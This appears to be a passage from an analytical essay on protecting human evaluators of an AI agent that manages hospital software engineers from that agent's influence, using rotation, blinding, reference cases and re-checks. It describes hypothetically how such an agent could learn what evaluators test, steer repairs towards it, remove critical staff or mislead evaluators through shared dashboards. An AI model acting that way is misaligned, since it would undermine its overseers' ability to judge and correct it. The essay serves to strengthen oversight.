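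Better evidence comes from US banks with state charters. State and federal examiners alternate at many of them, on a timetable the banks do not choose. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, so a bank's rating depended partly on which agency examined it. State examiners later reversed some of the federal downgrades.

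The AI agent's owners could alternate two teams of evaluators in the same way. Each team would return to software it already knew, and neither could assume that the other shared its opinion. But state and federal examiners differed because they belonged to different institutions, so two teams with the same training and paid by the same organization might agree with each other.

### The cost of starting again

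A new evaluator knows less than the one she replaces. Suppose she catches 30% of serious faults in her first quarter and 60% in every later one. Evaluators then catch an average of 56% with two-year terms and 53% with one-year terms. With three-month terms, they catch only 30% because they never get past their first quarter. On these invented numbers, yearly rotation reduces the share of faults caught only slightly, but in the opinion model the evaluators' view has almost settled within a year.

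Learning to evaluate well may take much longer. In Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor, estimated that a new audit partner needs two to three years to learn the work, and a new firm perhaps a year more. If evaluators of AI agents need even half that time, any term long enough for them to become good at the work is also long enough for the engineers' opinions to reach them.

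Replacing one of the three evaluators at a time would preserve more knowledge, but the newcomer would join two colleagues whose views had already settled. The company would have to keep their opinions from her until she had run some of her own tests.

Rotation also requires more people. If three evaluators serve for three months at a time and must then stay away for a year, the company needs fifteen of them. Few organizations can do this work, and METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. US audit rules allow for such shortages. An audit firm with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners doesn't have to rotate its partners if the audit regulator reviews each of those audits at least every three years. An occasional outside review might also suit AI evaluators better than frequent rotation.

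The company should also set each evaluator's term in advance and make it hard to change. If managers can end a term early, they can remove a sceptical evaluator and present the removal as rotation. If they can renew a term, the evaluator has a reason to please them.

### An agent that stays

Human managers eventually move on, but an AI agent can stay in charge of the same engineers through many rotations of evaluators. Barring the agent from contacting the evaluators doesn't stop the engineers from telling it what the evaluators asked. After eight rotations, the agent could have a record of what eight sets of evaluators tested, while the ninth set is just starting. Even an influence-limited agent might then direct repairs towards whatever evaluators usually test.

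Agents also forget, as Luna did with its staff handbook. If a company replaces the model that runs its agent during an evaluator's term, some of what she has learned about the agent's behaviour goes out of date. But the new model can inherit the old one's templates, fault labels and staff, so replacing it does not give the evaluators a new working environment.

An office's norms also persist after an evaluator leaves. A new evaluator may be the only person in the office who thinks that a roster published at 12:50 is late, which is one of the best reasons to rotate. However, she may assume that the number of late rosters on her first day is normal. In the earlier example, the rate of late rosters more than tripled over twelve releases. If three evaluators cover four releases each, each sees a rise of only 46%. An evaluator who stayed for all twelve might have noticed the full increase. The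 handover file should therefore include the original standard and the original rate as well as the latest figures.

### Moving the workers instead

The company could keep the same evaluators and rotate the engineers, so that some of the people the evaluators talk to have spent little time under the agent. Suppose newcomers hold the view they would have formed without the agent's encouragement, 0.6, while the others stay at 0.9. If six of the twelve engineers are newcomers, w falls to 0.75 and the evaluators settle at about 0.63 instead of 0.70. With eight newcomers, they settle at 0.60. Unlike rotating evaluators, rotating engineers lowers the level at which the evaluators' view settles, but holding it at 0.60 would require the company to keep two thirds of the team new.

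The Argentine evidence arguably supports rotating workers more directly than rotating evaluators. An engineer, like a loan officer, both does the work and reports on how well it is going. If she knows a colleague will take over her code in June, she has a reason to report the double-booking fault in May. Her successor can also inspect the code, whereas a crop loan to a farmer without accounts leaves no such record.

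Engineers who have moved to another team may be the evaluators' best sources of information. They know the software, and the agent no longer sets their tasks or reviews their code. Compulsory leave is an easier alternative to moving people. US bank regulators have long advised banks to make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year, partly because whoever does their work in the meantime may discover anything they have been hiding.

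Constantly moving engineers between teams would slow the work and leave fewer people who remember why the software does what it does, so the evaluators might hear fewer warnings as well as less enthusiasm. The company would have to decide who moves, because the agent could otherwise send its critics away, citing ordinary reasons. If the same agent directs every team, moving engineers won't bring in anyone new to its influence, because they will already have been taking its instructions.

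## What can blinding hide from an evaluator?

Isolation and rotation limit whom an evaluator meets and for how long, while blinding hides certain facts from her when she judges. An evaluator who has heard all year that the agent is brilliant can't favour its work if she doesn't know which work is the agent's.

A company can hide three things from her, and each takes a different measure.

| What the company hides | How | What can still reach the evaluator |
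| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose work it is | Remove names and mix the work with other teams' | A recognisable style or subject |
| What workers think of it | Remove praise, complaints and summaries from the file | Whatever she heard before she opened the file |
| What verdict others expect | Have evaluators score alone, without earlier verdicts or launch dates | Hints from how the company behaves |

Blinding can hide workers' names, their opinions and the result people expect, but hiding one doesn't necessarily hide the others. A file with no names in it can still include the sentence "our best release yet", and an evaluator who never sees that sentence may still know that the sales staff have promised hospitals direct updates from June. Expectations are probably the easiest of the three to hide, since the evaluators only have to write down their scores before they talk to each other. Workers'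 opinions are the hardest, because a warning is also an opinion. The file should keep specific observations, such as "I watched it double-book a nurse", but not general verdicts, such as "this release is a mess".

### A procedure for the hospital software company

Suppose the evaluators want to know how well the agent's engineers repair faults, and the company has other engineering teams with human managers. A third party who takes no direction from the agent could run the comparison:

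1. Draw 50 repairs at random from the records of the agent's team and 50 from the other teams, matched for size and type of fault.
2. Remove names, dates, code comments and remarks about quality, and put every item into the same layout.
3. Shuffle the 100 items, number them, and keep the key that records where each came from.
4. Give the items to each evaluator with a written standard, and have her score them alone.
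5. Match the scores to the key once every evaluator has handed hers in.

The 50 repairs are drawn at random because a team that picked its own would send its best ones. Removing the code comments also keeps the evaluator from reading text the agent may have drafted, which isolation did not prevent.

Suppose that, without bias, the evaluators would give the agent's team an average of 70 out of 100 and the others 72. After a year of contact with enthusiastic engineers, they add 5 points to any repair they know is the agent's. The agent's team then wins 75 to 72 without blinding and loses 72 to 70 with perfect blinding. If the evaluators recognise 40% of its repairs, the average bonus is 2 points and the teams tie.

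### Assessors who know which patients had the treatment

Clinical trials provide the best evidence on how much such knowledge matters. In many trials, the assessor who decides whether each patient got better doesn't know who received the treatment. In 2012 Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, reviewed 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed.

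The review compares odds ratios, which here are the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If half of untreated wounds fail to heal and blinded assessors find that a treatment cuts this to 40%, a bias of that size would make it look like 30%, doubling the apparent benefit.

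In the median trial, reclassifying only 3% of patients would have removed this bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, so a company can't rule out bias by showing that its evaluators mostly agree with an outsider.

The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors among untreated patients and 35% fewer among treated ones. Evaluators with a similar bias would overlook some faults in every team's work and more in the agent's.

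Hróbjartsson and colleagues followed this in 2013 with a review of outcomes measured on scales, such as symptom severity. Unblinded assessors exaggerated those effects by 0.23 standard deviations, according to the summary in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. A treatment effect of that size is conventionally considered small, but many real treatments have effects no larger.

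Individual trials varied widely around these averages. In the 2012 review, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so in some trials the unblinded assessors rated the new treatment less favourably than the blinded ones did. Hróbjartsson and colleagues attribute the bias to assessors' hopes or expectations, and they advise against using their average as a correction factor. They think some assessors were largely neutral, in which case the bias among those with strong expectations must have been larger than average. Evaluators who have spent months with twelve enthusiastic engineers seem more likely to have strong expectations than to be neutral.

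### Why MetaBLIND found no difference

A larger study, MetaBLIND, did not find this exaggeration. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) used 142 meta-analyses, each pooling trials on one question, and compared the blinded and unblinded trials within each. They covered 1,153 trials in total. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the study drew on 397 trials and found an average ratio of 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no exaggeration. There was also no clear pattern by how subjective the outcome was, and the result surprised the researchers.

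The 2012 review compared blinded and unblinded assessors who judged largely the same patients, so little except blinding could explain differences in their answers. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which differ in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues give the example of trials run under everyday conditions, which may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. Those smaller benefits could offset the exaggeration caused by a lack of blinding. The researchers adjusted for several such differences one at a time, but could not adjust for them all together or for any they had not measured.

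Some assessors whom trial reports describe as blinded will also have found out who had the treatment. This would shrink the difference, but it can't easily explain MetaBLIND's result by itself. If the true ratio were 0.64 and half of the blinded trials had completely lost their blinding, MetaBLIND should still have found a ratio of about 0.80, which lies outside its interval.

Selection may have affected both studies. MetaBLIND could use only questions that researchers had studied both with and without blinding, so it left out fields where everyone blinds because they think it essential. The 2012 review depended on an unusual design, and 17 of its 21 trials had clearly subjective outcomes. Chance may also have contributed. The two intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of about 10% is compatible with both.

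*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later systematic review, rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials. The hospital company needs to know whether the same repair would get a different score if the evaluator knew who made it, and the within-trial comparison is also closer to that question. MetaBLIND is still a good reason not to expect a 36% exaggeration everywhere. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials continue blinding assessors, at least until someone repeats the study.

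### Patients who tell the assessor

Trials of talking therapies come closest to the arrangement of agent, workers and evaluators. A therapist influences a patient, and the patient then talks to an assessor who has never met the therapist. The assessor has to talk to the patient, who is the main source of evidence, but the patient knows which treatment he had and may well mention it.

*Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 trials from leading psychiatry journals. Assessors were blinded in 44 of them, and 27 of those reports explained how the researchers maintained the blinding. The most common precaution, in 16 trials, was to reduce the risk that patients would reveal their treatment, usually by asking them not to mention it. Patients can still reveal it by accident, for instance by using an idea they learned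 in therapy. Similarly, an engineer who describes a fault in the agent's favourite phrase would reveal the agent's involvement to the evaluator.

Many trials also plan for disclosures of a patient's treatment. In *Testing the combination of Feeling Safe and peer counselling*, the protocol for a trial with people who have persecutory delusions, an assessor who learns the treatment stops the interview and a colleague finishes it. The first assessor never assesses that patient again, and the researchers count the incident. *Study protocol of a randomized controlled superiority trial*, which concerns online therapy for post-traumatic stress, has a second blinded assessor redo the diagnosis after a disclosure. O’Keeffe found two trials that recorded interviews so that a new assessor could rate them with the revealing remarks removed. The protocol in *Home-based reach-to-grasp training for people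 after stroke* gives the assessor and physiotherapist separate offices, telephones and filing space.

The hospital company could copy most of this, but it has only three evaluators, so it would soon run out of replacements. One remark can also reveal more there. A patient's remark reveals one patient's treatment, whereas an engineer who mentions how her team always fixes roster faults may reveal the source of 50 repairs at once.

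It is harder to find counts of how often patients disclose their treatment than rules about what to do when they do. *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome* describes a stroke trial, IMS III, whose assessors were supposed to report any disclosure as a breach of protocol but reported none. The analysis covers 459 patients, so if the assessors had reported every disclosure, the true rate was very probably below 0.7%. But the researchers say they don't know what patients said in the interviews. Few people are eager to report a breach in their own work, so a company that wants an honest count should make clear that evaluators won't be penalized for reporting one.

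### How often reviewers recognise an author

Scientific journals and conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers. In an experiment at a 2017 computer science conference, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues had the same papers reviewed with and without the authors' names. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies.

Removing names works fairly well for a single reviewer and less well for a group. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) reports on three software conferences that asked reviewers to guess who had written each paper. Across the conferences, 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. But each paper had several reviewers, and for 25% to 56% of papers at least one of them correctly named an author. Similarly, if three evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of recognising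 a repair, there is a 49% chance that at least one will, and anyone who does may tell the others.

Reviewers who considered themselves experts guessed more often than others, but no more accurately. That is mildly encouraging for a company whose evaluators know the field well. But blinding is harder for the company in another way, because a reviewer has to pick an author from a whole research field, while an evaluator only has to decide whether a repair came from the agent's team, which she may have spent months with.

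A language model may also recognise an author when a human reader doesn't. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) finds that language models can pick up signs of authorship in papers without names, including how little-known authors frame a problem. It concludes that anonymity is a "probabilistic safeguard" and that it protects some fields less than others. An evaluator who asks an AI assistant to summarise the 100 repairs might learn their source without wanting to. The agent's team may be especially easy to recognise, because the agent reviews all twelve engineers' code and they probably pick up the same habits from it.

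Some critics call anonymous review "review theater". *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) relays one critic's argument that authors are often impossible to hide and that conferences remove names instead of making harder reforms, such as choosing a more representative set of reviewers. The paper takes a more favourable view, interpreting the evidence on guessing authors' identities as showing that anonymity is imperfect but effective. The critics' charge would be fair against a company that advertised its blind scoring but did nothing about the lunches that influenced the rest of the verdict.

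### Asking evaluators to guess

A company can test its blinding by asking evaluators where each item came from. If half of the 100 repairs are the agent's, someone guessing at random will get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5 (the square root of 100 × ½ × ½). An evaluator who gets 70 right is four standard deviations above that. A random guesser would get 70 or more right only about once in 25,000 attempts, so the blinding has failed.

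The score also roughly shows how badly the blinding failed. An evaluator who recognises a share r of the items and guesses the rest will score 50 + 50r on average. A score of 70 therefore suggests that she recognised 40% of them. In the earlier example, recognising that many was enough to turn a narrow loss for the agent's team into a tie.

A score near 50 out of 100 is only weak evidence that an evaluator is guessing. An evaluator who recognises one item in ten and guesses the rest will average 55. If the company raises the alarm at 59 or more, which a random guesser reaches about 4% of the time, it would catch her only about a quarter of the time. It would need around 600 items to catch her four times out of five.

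The mix of items also affects how many an evaluator can get right by guessing. If only 20 of the 100 repairs were the agent's, an evaluator could get 80 right by attributing every repair to the other teams. IMS III assigned two patients to treatment for every one to control, so an assessor who guessed at random in those proportions would have been right 55.6% of the time.

A more serious difficulty is that evaluators may guess the source of a repair from its quality. Suppose 35 of the agent's 50 repairs are good and 20 of the other teams' 50 are. An evaluator who recognises none of the repairs, but believes that the agent does good work, guesses that every good repair is the agent's and every poor one is somebody else's. She gets 65 right (35 good and 30 poor), three standard deviations above chance. Her blinding is intact, but she has combined accurate scores with a prejudice. The reviewers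 at two of the software conferences may have done something similar, as they seemed more willing to guess who wrote a paper when they wanted to accept it.

Trial researchers have argued for years about whether to test how well blinding worked. In 2001 CONSORT, the main reporting standard for clinical trials, recommended that researchers report the result, but later versions dropped the recommendation. In *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, Webster, Bishop and colleagues agree that the results can mislead but ask whether researchers have been too quick to dismiss the tests.

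The hospital company can avoid some of the confusion by asking the evaluator to give reasons for her guesses, as *Reducing the impact of diabetic foot ulcers (REDUCE)* does in its plan for a trial now under way. "It mentions the midnight fault" points to something the third party forgot to remove, whereas "it was well done" does not. The company can also look only at repairs that got the same score. If the evaluator still guesses better than chance, she is going by something other than quality. Or the company can have people who know the team, but have no part in the verdict, do the guessing, so that the evaluators never have to think about whose work they are reading.

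### Work that has no equal

The procedure needs other teams that do comparable work. If only the agent's engineers handle overnight scheduling, an evaluator will know that any repair to it is theirs. The third party could use repairs from before the agent took over, but the software has changed since, and an evaluator may recognise an old version. Other companies might supply repairs if they were willing to share their code.

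The evaluators may have nothing to compare the agent with for the most important part of their verdict. The owners want to know whether the agent should send updates to hospitals without a human sign-off, and no other team has done that. Anand, Norrie and colleagues (2020) make a related complaint about medicine in *Fool's gold?*, arguing that blinding can complicate a study needlessly or produce results that no longer answer the clinical question. A hundred anonymous repairs can show how well the agent's engineers repair faults, but they show much less about what the agent would do with more authority. To assess that, the evaluators have to know that they are judging the agent.

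Blind scoring also takes time. At half an hour per repair, each of the three evaluators would spend 50 hours a quarter scoring 100 repairs, not counting the third party's work.

### Context that a safety judgement needs

Removing remarks from a file can remove the explanation of why something is safe or dangerous. Suppose a repair switches off the double-booking check for one ward. This is harmless if the ward is about to close and has no more shifts to fill, and reckless otherwise. An evaluator who sees only the code can't tell whether the ward is closing.

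Trials that blind their assessors make exceptions for this sort of case. In *Supporting Healthcare and Paramedic Employees (SHAPE)*, a trial of coaching for health workers, the team may tell an assessor which group a participant was in if the interview raises a safety concern, but only after the assessment is complete. The online therapy trial also allows researchers to reveal the treatment when a decision about a patient's care depends on it.

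The hospital company could adopt the same order. An evaluator would score the repair blind and hand in the score before reading the full record. She could then change the score only if she gave a written reason, and the company should keep both scores. If she finds something dangerous, she should be able to have the third party trace the repair without waiting for the other evaluators to finish.

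### Standards the evaluators already share

Blinding hides facts about the work, but the evaluator still applies her own idea of what is acceptable. If she has come to think that a roster published at 12:50 is on time, she will think so no matter who published it.

Suppose the evaluators score 50 rosters from the agent's team and 50 from another team. Twenty from the agent's team and five from the other came out less than an hour after the noon deadline. Under the original standard these late rosters fail, so 30 from the agent's team pass and 45 from the other. Under the looser standard that the agent's routines have made normal, all 100 pass and the teams look equally good. Evaluators who used the looser standard would miss the difference even if nobody could guess which team produced each roster. The written standard they receive with the items should therefore be the original one, and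 the agent's team should have no part in writing it.

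## How can one tell whether evaluators have been influenced?

A favourable verdict can't show whether evaluators were influenced, because good work and leakage can both produce it. Suppose half of last year's releases were sound, and the evaluators approved 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, for an overall approval rate of 50%. This year they approve 70%. The owners would see that increase if 83% of releases were now sound and the evaluators were as strict as before, but also if the releases were no better and the evaluators now approved 95% of the sound ones and 45% of the unsound ones.

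The company needs to compare the evaluators' verdicts with something the engineers could not have affected. Asking the evaluators is unlikely to help, since people often don't notice what has affected their judgement. The company can make the comparison in three ways.

| Test | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators judge old cases whose right answer is known | A change in the evaluators from a change in the work | The engineers' influence from tiredness or any other cause of drift |
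| Cases go at random to evaluators who meet the engineers and evaluators who don't | The effect of contact from drift that affects everyone | Leakage from useful information |
| A second team re-examines a random sample | Verdicts that hold up from verdicts that don't | An influenced evaluator from a careless one |

### Reference cases

A reference case is a piece of work for which the company already knows the right verdict, such as an old release whose faults hospitals later reported, or a repair in which a third party has planted a fault. Evaluators judge the same set of cases when they start and again every few months, so a change in their verdicts means that the way they judge has changed.

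*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which researchers showed fingerprint examiners prints they had judged before, and led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

The confession or alibi may not explain all of that 17%. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* shows that examiners also change their minds when nobody has given them a reason to, so the company has to allow for ordinary inconsistency. The direction of the changes helps distinguish inconsistency from influence. If an evaluator re-judges 40 cases and changes eight verdicts, four each way, she is probably just inconsistent. Chance alone would make at least seven of the eight changes go towards approval only 3.5%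 of the time.

The set of releases used to test evaluators must include unsound ones, because an evaluator who had begun to approve everything would get a perfect score on a set of sound releases. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* models a similar shift in fingerprint examiners, who declare a match once two prints look similar enough. Lowering that threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones.

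Researchers who rely on human raters already use similar checks. In *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning*, raters returned to a common set of practice cases after every 20 new patients. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed 315 practitioners who rated people's functioning at home, at school and elsewhere. On the behaviour scale, the average correlation between their ratings and the correct answers fell from 0.953 to 0.885 after a year, then recovered to 0.945 among the 193 practitioners with three-year results.

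Correlation with the right scores is a poor measure of leakage because it stays the same when an evaluator adds ten points to every score. A company should worry about exactly that kind of inflation, so it should record how far each evaluator's scores are above or below the right ones. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* describes a more elaborate method, which estimates how severe each rater is and allows that severity to change over time.

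Reference cases have other weaknesses. An evaluator who remembers what she answered in March may repeat it in September, which hides any drift. She may also take more care than usual if she recognises a case as a test. The third party can reduce both problems by mixing the cases in with current work and changing their surface details. A harder problem is that no reference case can directly test the decision about wider authority, because that decision has no known right answer.

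### Exposed and isolated panels

Reference cases can show that evaluators have become more lenient, but not that the engineers caused it. To test whether they did, the company could send each new case at random to one of two panels, one that works among the engineers as usual and one that never meets them. If the owners are pressing everyone to approve more, that will affect both panels, so a difference between the panels suggests that contact with the engineers is the cause.

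The company should also assign evaluators to panels at random. Studies of essay marking and similar work give strong evidence that some raters are much harsher than others, according to *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*. A panel that happened to get the most lenient raters would look influenced even if its members had never spoken to an engineer.

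A difference between the panels may also be a good sign. The exposed panel hears things from the engineers that the isolated panel doesn't, and some of them are true and useful. Suppose each panel judges 100 cases, of which 70 are sound:

| Panel | Sound cases approved (of 70) | Unsound cases approved (of 30) | Total approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Exposed and better informed | 66 | 4 | 70 |
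| Exposed and more lenient | 56 | 14 | 70 |

The company can't tell from the approval rate whether a panel is better informed or just more lenient. A better-informed panel makes fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections, while a panel that has only lowered its threshold makes fewer wrong rejections but more wrong approvals. To measure both kinds of mistake, the company has to include at least some reference cases, for which the correct decision is already known.

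### How many evaluators the panel test needs

Suppose the exposed panel would approve 70% of cases in the long run and the isolated panel 50%. By convention, a test should have no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its power). The number of cases each panel needs is then

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / 0.2² ≈ 93.

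The 0.6 is the average of the two approval rates, and the 0.2 is the difference between them. The 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% and the 80%.

This formula assumes that the 93 verdicts are independent. They won't be if one person gives ten of them, because a harsh evaluator is harsh ten times. Medical researchers have the same problem in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, set out the standard correction, which is the one that applied earlier to engineers with similar errors. It multiplies the number of cases by

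1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of verdicts per evaluator and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same person. With ten verdicts each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. Each panel then needs 135 cases and 14 evaluators, so the company would need 28 evaluators and 270 cases. METR's whole team at Anthropic has six people.

Each additional case an evaluator judges adds less information than the one before. Hemming and colleagues show that the number of evaluators per panel must exceed n × ρ, which here is 93 × 0.05, or 4.65. Five evaluators would be enough, but each would have to judge 253 cases. Three could never be enough, because even an unlimited number of their verdicts would be worth only 60 independent ones (3/0.05), fewer than the 93 needed.

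| Correlation between one person's verdicts | Cases per panel, at ten each | Evaluators per panel, at ten each | Fewest evaluators, with unlimited cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 135 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 177 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 261 | 27 | 19 |

The value 0.05 is a guess. Correlations between 0 and 0.1 are common in medical trials, but those are between patients at the same clinic, and verdicts from the same judge could well be more strongly correlated.

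Three evaluators per panel are also too few for a simpler reason. Six people can be split into two panels of three in 20 ways. If all three exposed evaluators approve more than all three isolated ones, chance alone would still produce a split that extreme, in either direction, 10% of the time (2 of the 20 ways). With four on each panel there are 70 ways, and the figure falls to 3%. This is why *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) gives four groups per arm as the minimum for such a test. It also recommends a correction when a trial has fewer than about 40 groups in total, so 14 evaluators per panel is slightly optimistic.

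The hospital software company has only three evaluators, so it can't show a leak of this size with a panel test. Even with three evaluators on each panel and ten cases each, the test would miss a 20-point leak about three times in four. Finding no leak would therefore be little reassurance, but a manager could still report that the company had looked for influence and found none. Smaller leaks are even harder to detect. To distinguish 60% from 50%, each panel would need 388 independent cases, or 57 evaluators at ten cases each.

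A company could run the test with fewer evaluators by having them all judge the same cases before anyone meets the engineers. Hemming and Taljaard note that such baseline measures can add a lot of statistical power, because the analysis can then allow for how harsh each person was to begin with. They also suggest having each group try both conditions in turn, but that works badly here because an evaluator who has spent time with the engineers can't forget what they told her. Several companies with similar agents could also pool their evaluators, although the influence might differ from one company to the next.

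### When the panels talk to each other

The panel test assumes that the isolated panel stays isolated. If its members talk with the exposed panel, they pick up the engineers' opinions second-hand and the two panels' verdicts become more alike. Trial researchers call this contamination. It makes the measured leak too small, and enough of it can hide even a large leak.

*A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) examined 234 trials of mental health treatments. The trials' researchers mostly attributed contamination to staff who treated patients in both groups, or to conversations between people in different groups. Only 23 trials counted how many people in the comparison group had received the treatment, and the median was 13%.

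If the isolated panel picked up the engineers' opinions on 13% of its cases, and those opinions had the same effect as on the exposed panel, it would approve 52.6% of cases instead of 50%. The measured leak would fall from 20 points to 17.4, and the test would need about 122 independent cases per panel instead of 93. If the isolated panel picked up the opinions on half its cases, the measured leak would be 10 points and the test would need about 356 cases per panel.

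Assigning whole groups to one treatment helps prevent contamination, since neighbours then mostly get the same thing. Some trials also leave a gap between groups. For *A cluster randomised controlled trial of the community effectiveness of two interventions*, researchers in rural Malawi studied only the villages near the centre of each zone, leaving a buffer around the edge. *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection* describes the "fried-egg" design, in which everyone in an area gets the vaccine or the control but researchers count cases only in the inner part, the yolk. Other trials use separate staff for each group or hold sessions at different times.

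*Mass drug administration trials of azithromycin* found that only four of thirty trials described any steps to keep treated and untreated communities apart. One of the four kept villages at least 15 km from each other. Evaluators in the same office can't be separated by that distance, but the hospital company could put the isolated panel in another building, give it its own contact for documents, and exclude from the count anyone with close friends on the other panel. It should also ask isolated evaluators what they have heard, since few trials measure this and it is easy to do.

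It is unclear how much these precautions achieve. Magill and colleagues found four trials that had assigned some people individually and others in groups. If contamination had been serious, the treatment should usually have looked weaker among people assigned individually, but it did so on only 8 of 21 outcomes. Assigning people in groups also introduces its own biases and requires more people. *Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities* cites a proposed rule that group assignment is worthwhile only when researchers expect more than 30% contamination.

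*Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* warns that contamination can exaggerate a difference between groups as well as hide it when it affects them unequally, and that a larger sample won't fix this. For example, if the only engineer who reaches the isolated panel resents the agent, that panel may approve 40% instead of 50%, and the measured influence will be 30 points instead of 20.

Shared documents cause a less obvious problem. If both panels read a dashboard that the agent designed, it will mislead both to a similar extent, and the comparison will show no difference. The test measures leakage only through routes closed to the isolated panel.

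### Re-examining a random sample

A second team avoids some of these difficulties by examining the work itself. It reviews a random sample of cases without seeing the first verdicts, and the company counts the disagreements. The second team can also be wrong, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove influence.

The best evidence that this can improve verdicts comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to have an audit every year, and they chose and paid the auditor. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost to take, so some were presumably making up readings.

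The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. The colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves, so they had no customers to please.
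4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, though suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just below the limit.

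In response, the plants' average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This overlap could also have contaminated the comparison. Tentative evidence suggests that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after the colleges visited one of those plants, apparently because the auditors realised their work there might be checked too.

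The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to work badly alone. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, however often the colleges checked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this evidence is not experimental.

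The auditors had a financial reason to misreport and probably knew when they were doing it, whereas an evaluator who has absorbed the engineers' enthusiasm believes her own verdict. A bonus for accuracy can make a dishonest auditor take the measurement, but it may do much less for an honest evaluator who is mistaken, just as tripling the pay did not help the people in Bonn who double-counted their evidence. Random re-checks also carry over best when a second person can test what was judged, as with smoke from a chimney.

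### A set of measures for the hospital software company

The company has too few evaluators (three) to use panels, but it can combine reference cases with a second team. Each quarter, the third party that runs the blind scoring could mix 20 reference cases, half of them unsound, with 80 current repairs from the agent's team and the others. A second team with no ties to the engineers would then score the same reference cases and a random 16 of the current repairs. At half an hour per item, this adds 10 hours of work for each evaluator and requires 18 hours from each member of the second team.

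| Evaluators on reference cases | Second team on current repairs | Likely explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As strict as before | Agrees | No leakage, or a blind spot that both teams share |
| As strict as before | Stricter | The evaluators favour current work, perhaps because they recognise it |
| More lenient | Stricter | The evaluators have drifted, and the engineers may be the cause |
| More lenient | Agrees | Both teams have drifted, or the current work is good enough to pass either standard |

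The second row is the most suspicious if the disagreements are mainly about the agent's team, because general tiredness would affect the reference cases as well. But the numbers are small, so the company would have to combine several quarters of results before it could tell a pattern from bad luck. If the evaluators wrongly approved 8 of the 80 repairs, the second team would have an 85% chance of seeing at least one of them, but on average it would see fewer than two.

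These tests detect influence after it has happened. To reduce it in the first place, the company can take one cheap measure against each of the four routes:

| Route | Cheapest useful measure | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Engineers state for each claim whether they tested it, saw it or heard it in a briefing | Engineers who have forgotten where they heard something, and talk that nobody writes down |
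| Shared documents | Evaluators choose their measures before the release and draw their own sample of the raw records | Faults that nobody recorded |
| Reputation | Evaluators score anonymous repairs before they read anything else about the agent | The decision about wider authority, for which they must know whom they are judging |
| Norms | Evaluators use the original written standard and compare each release with the original fault rates | Situations that the original standard doesn't cover |

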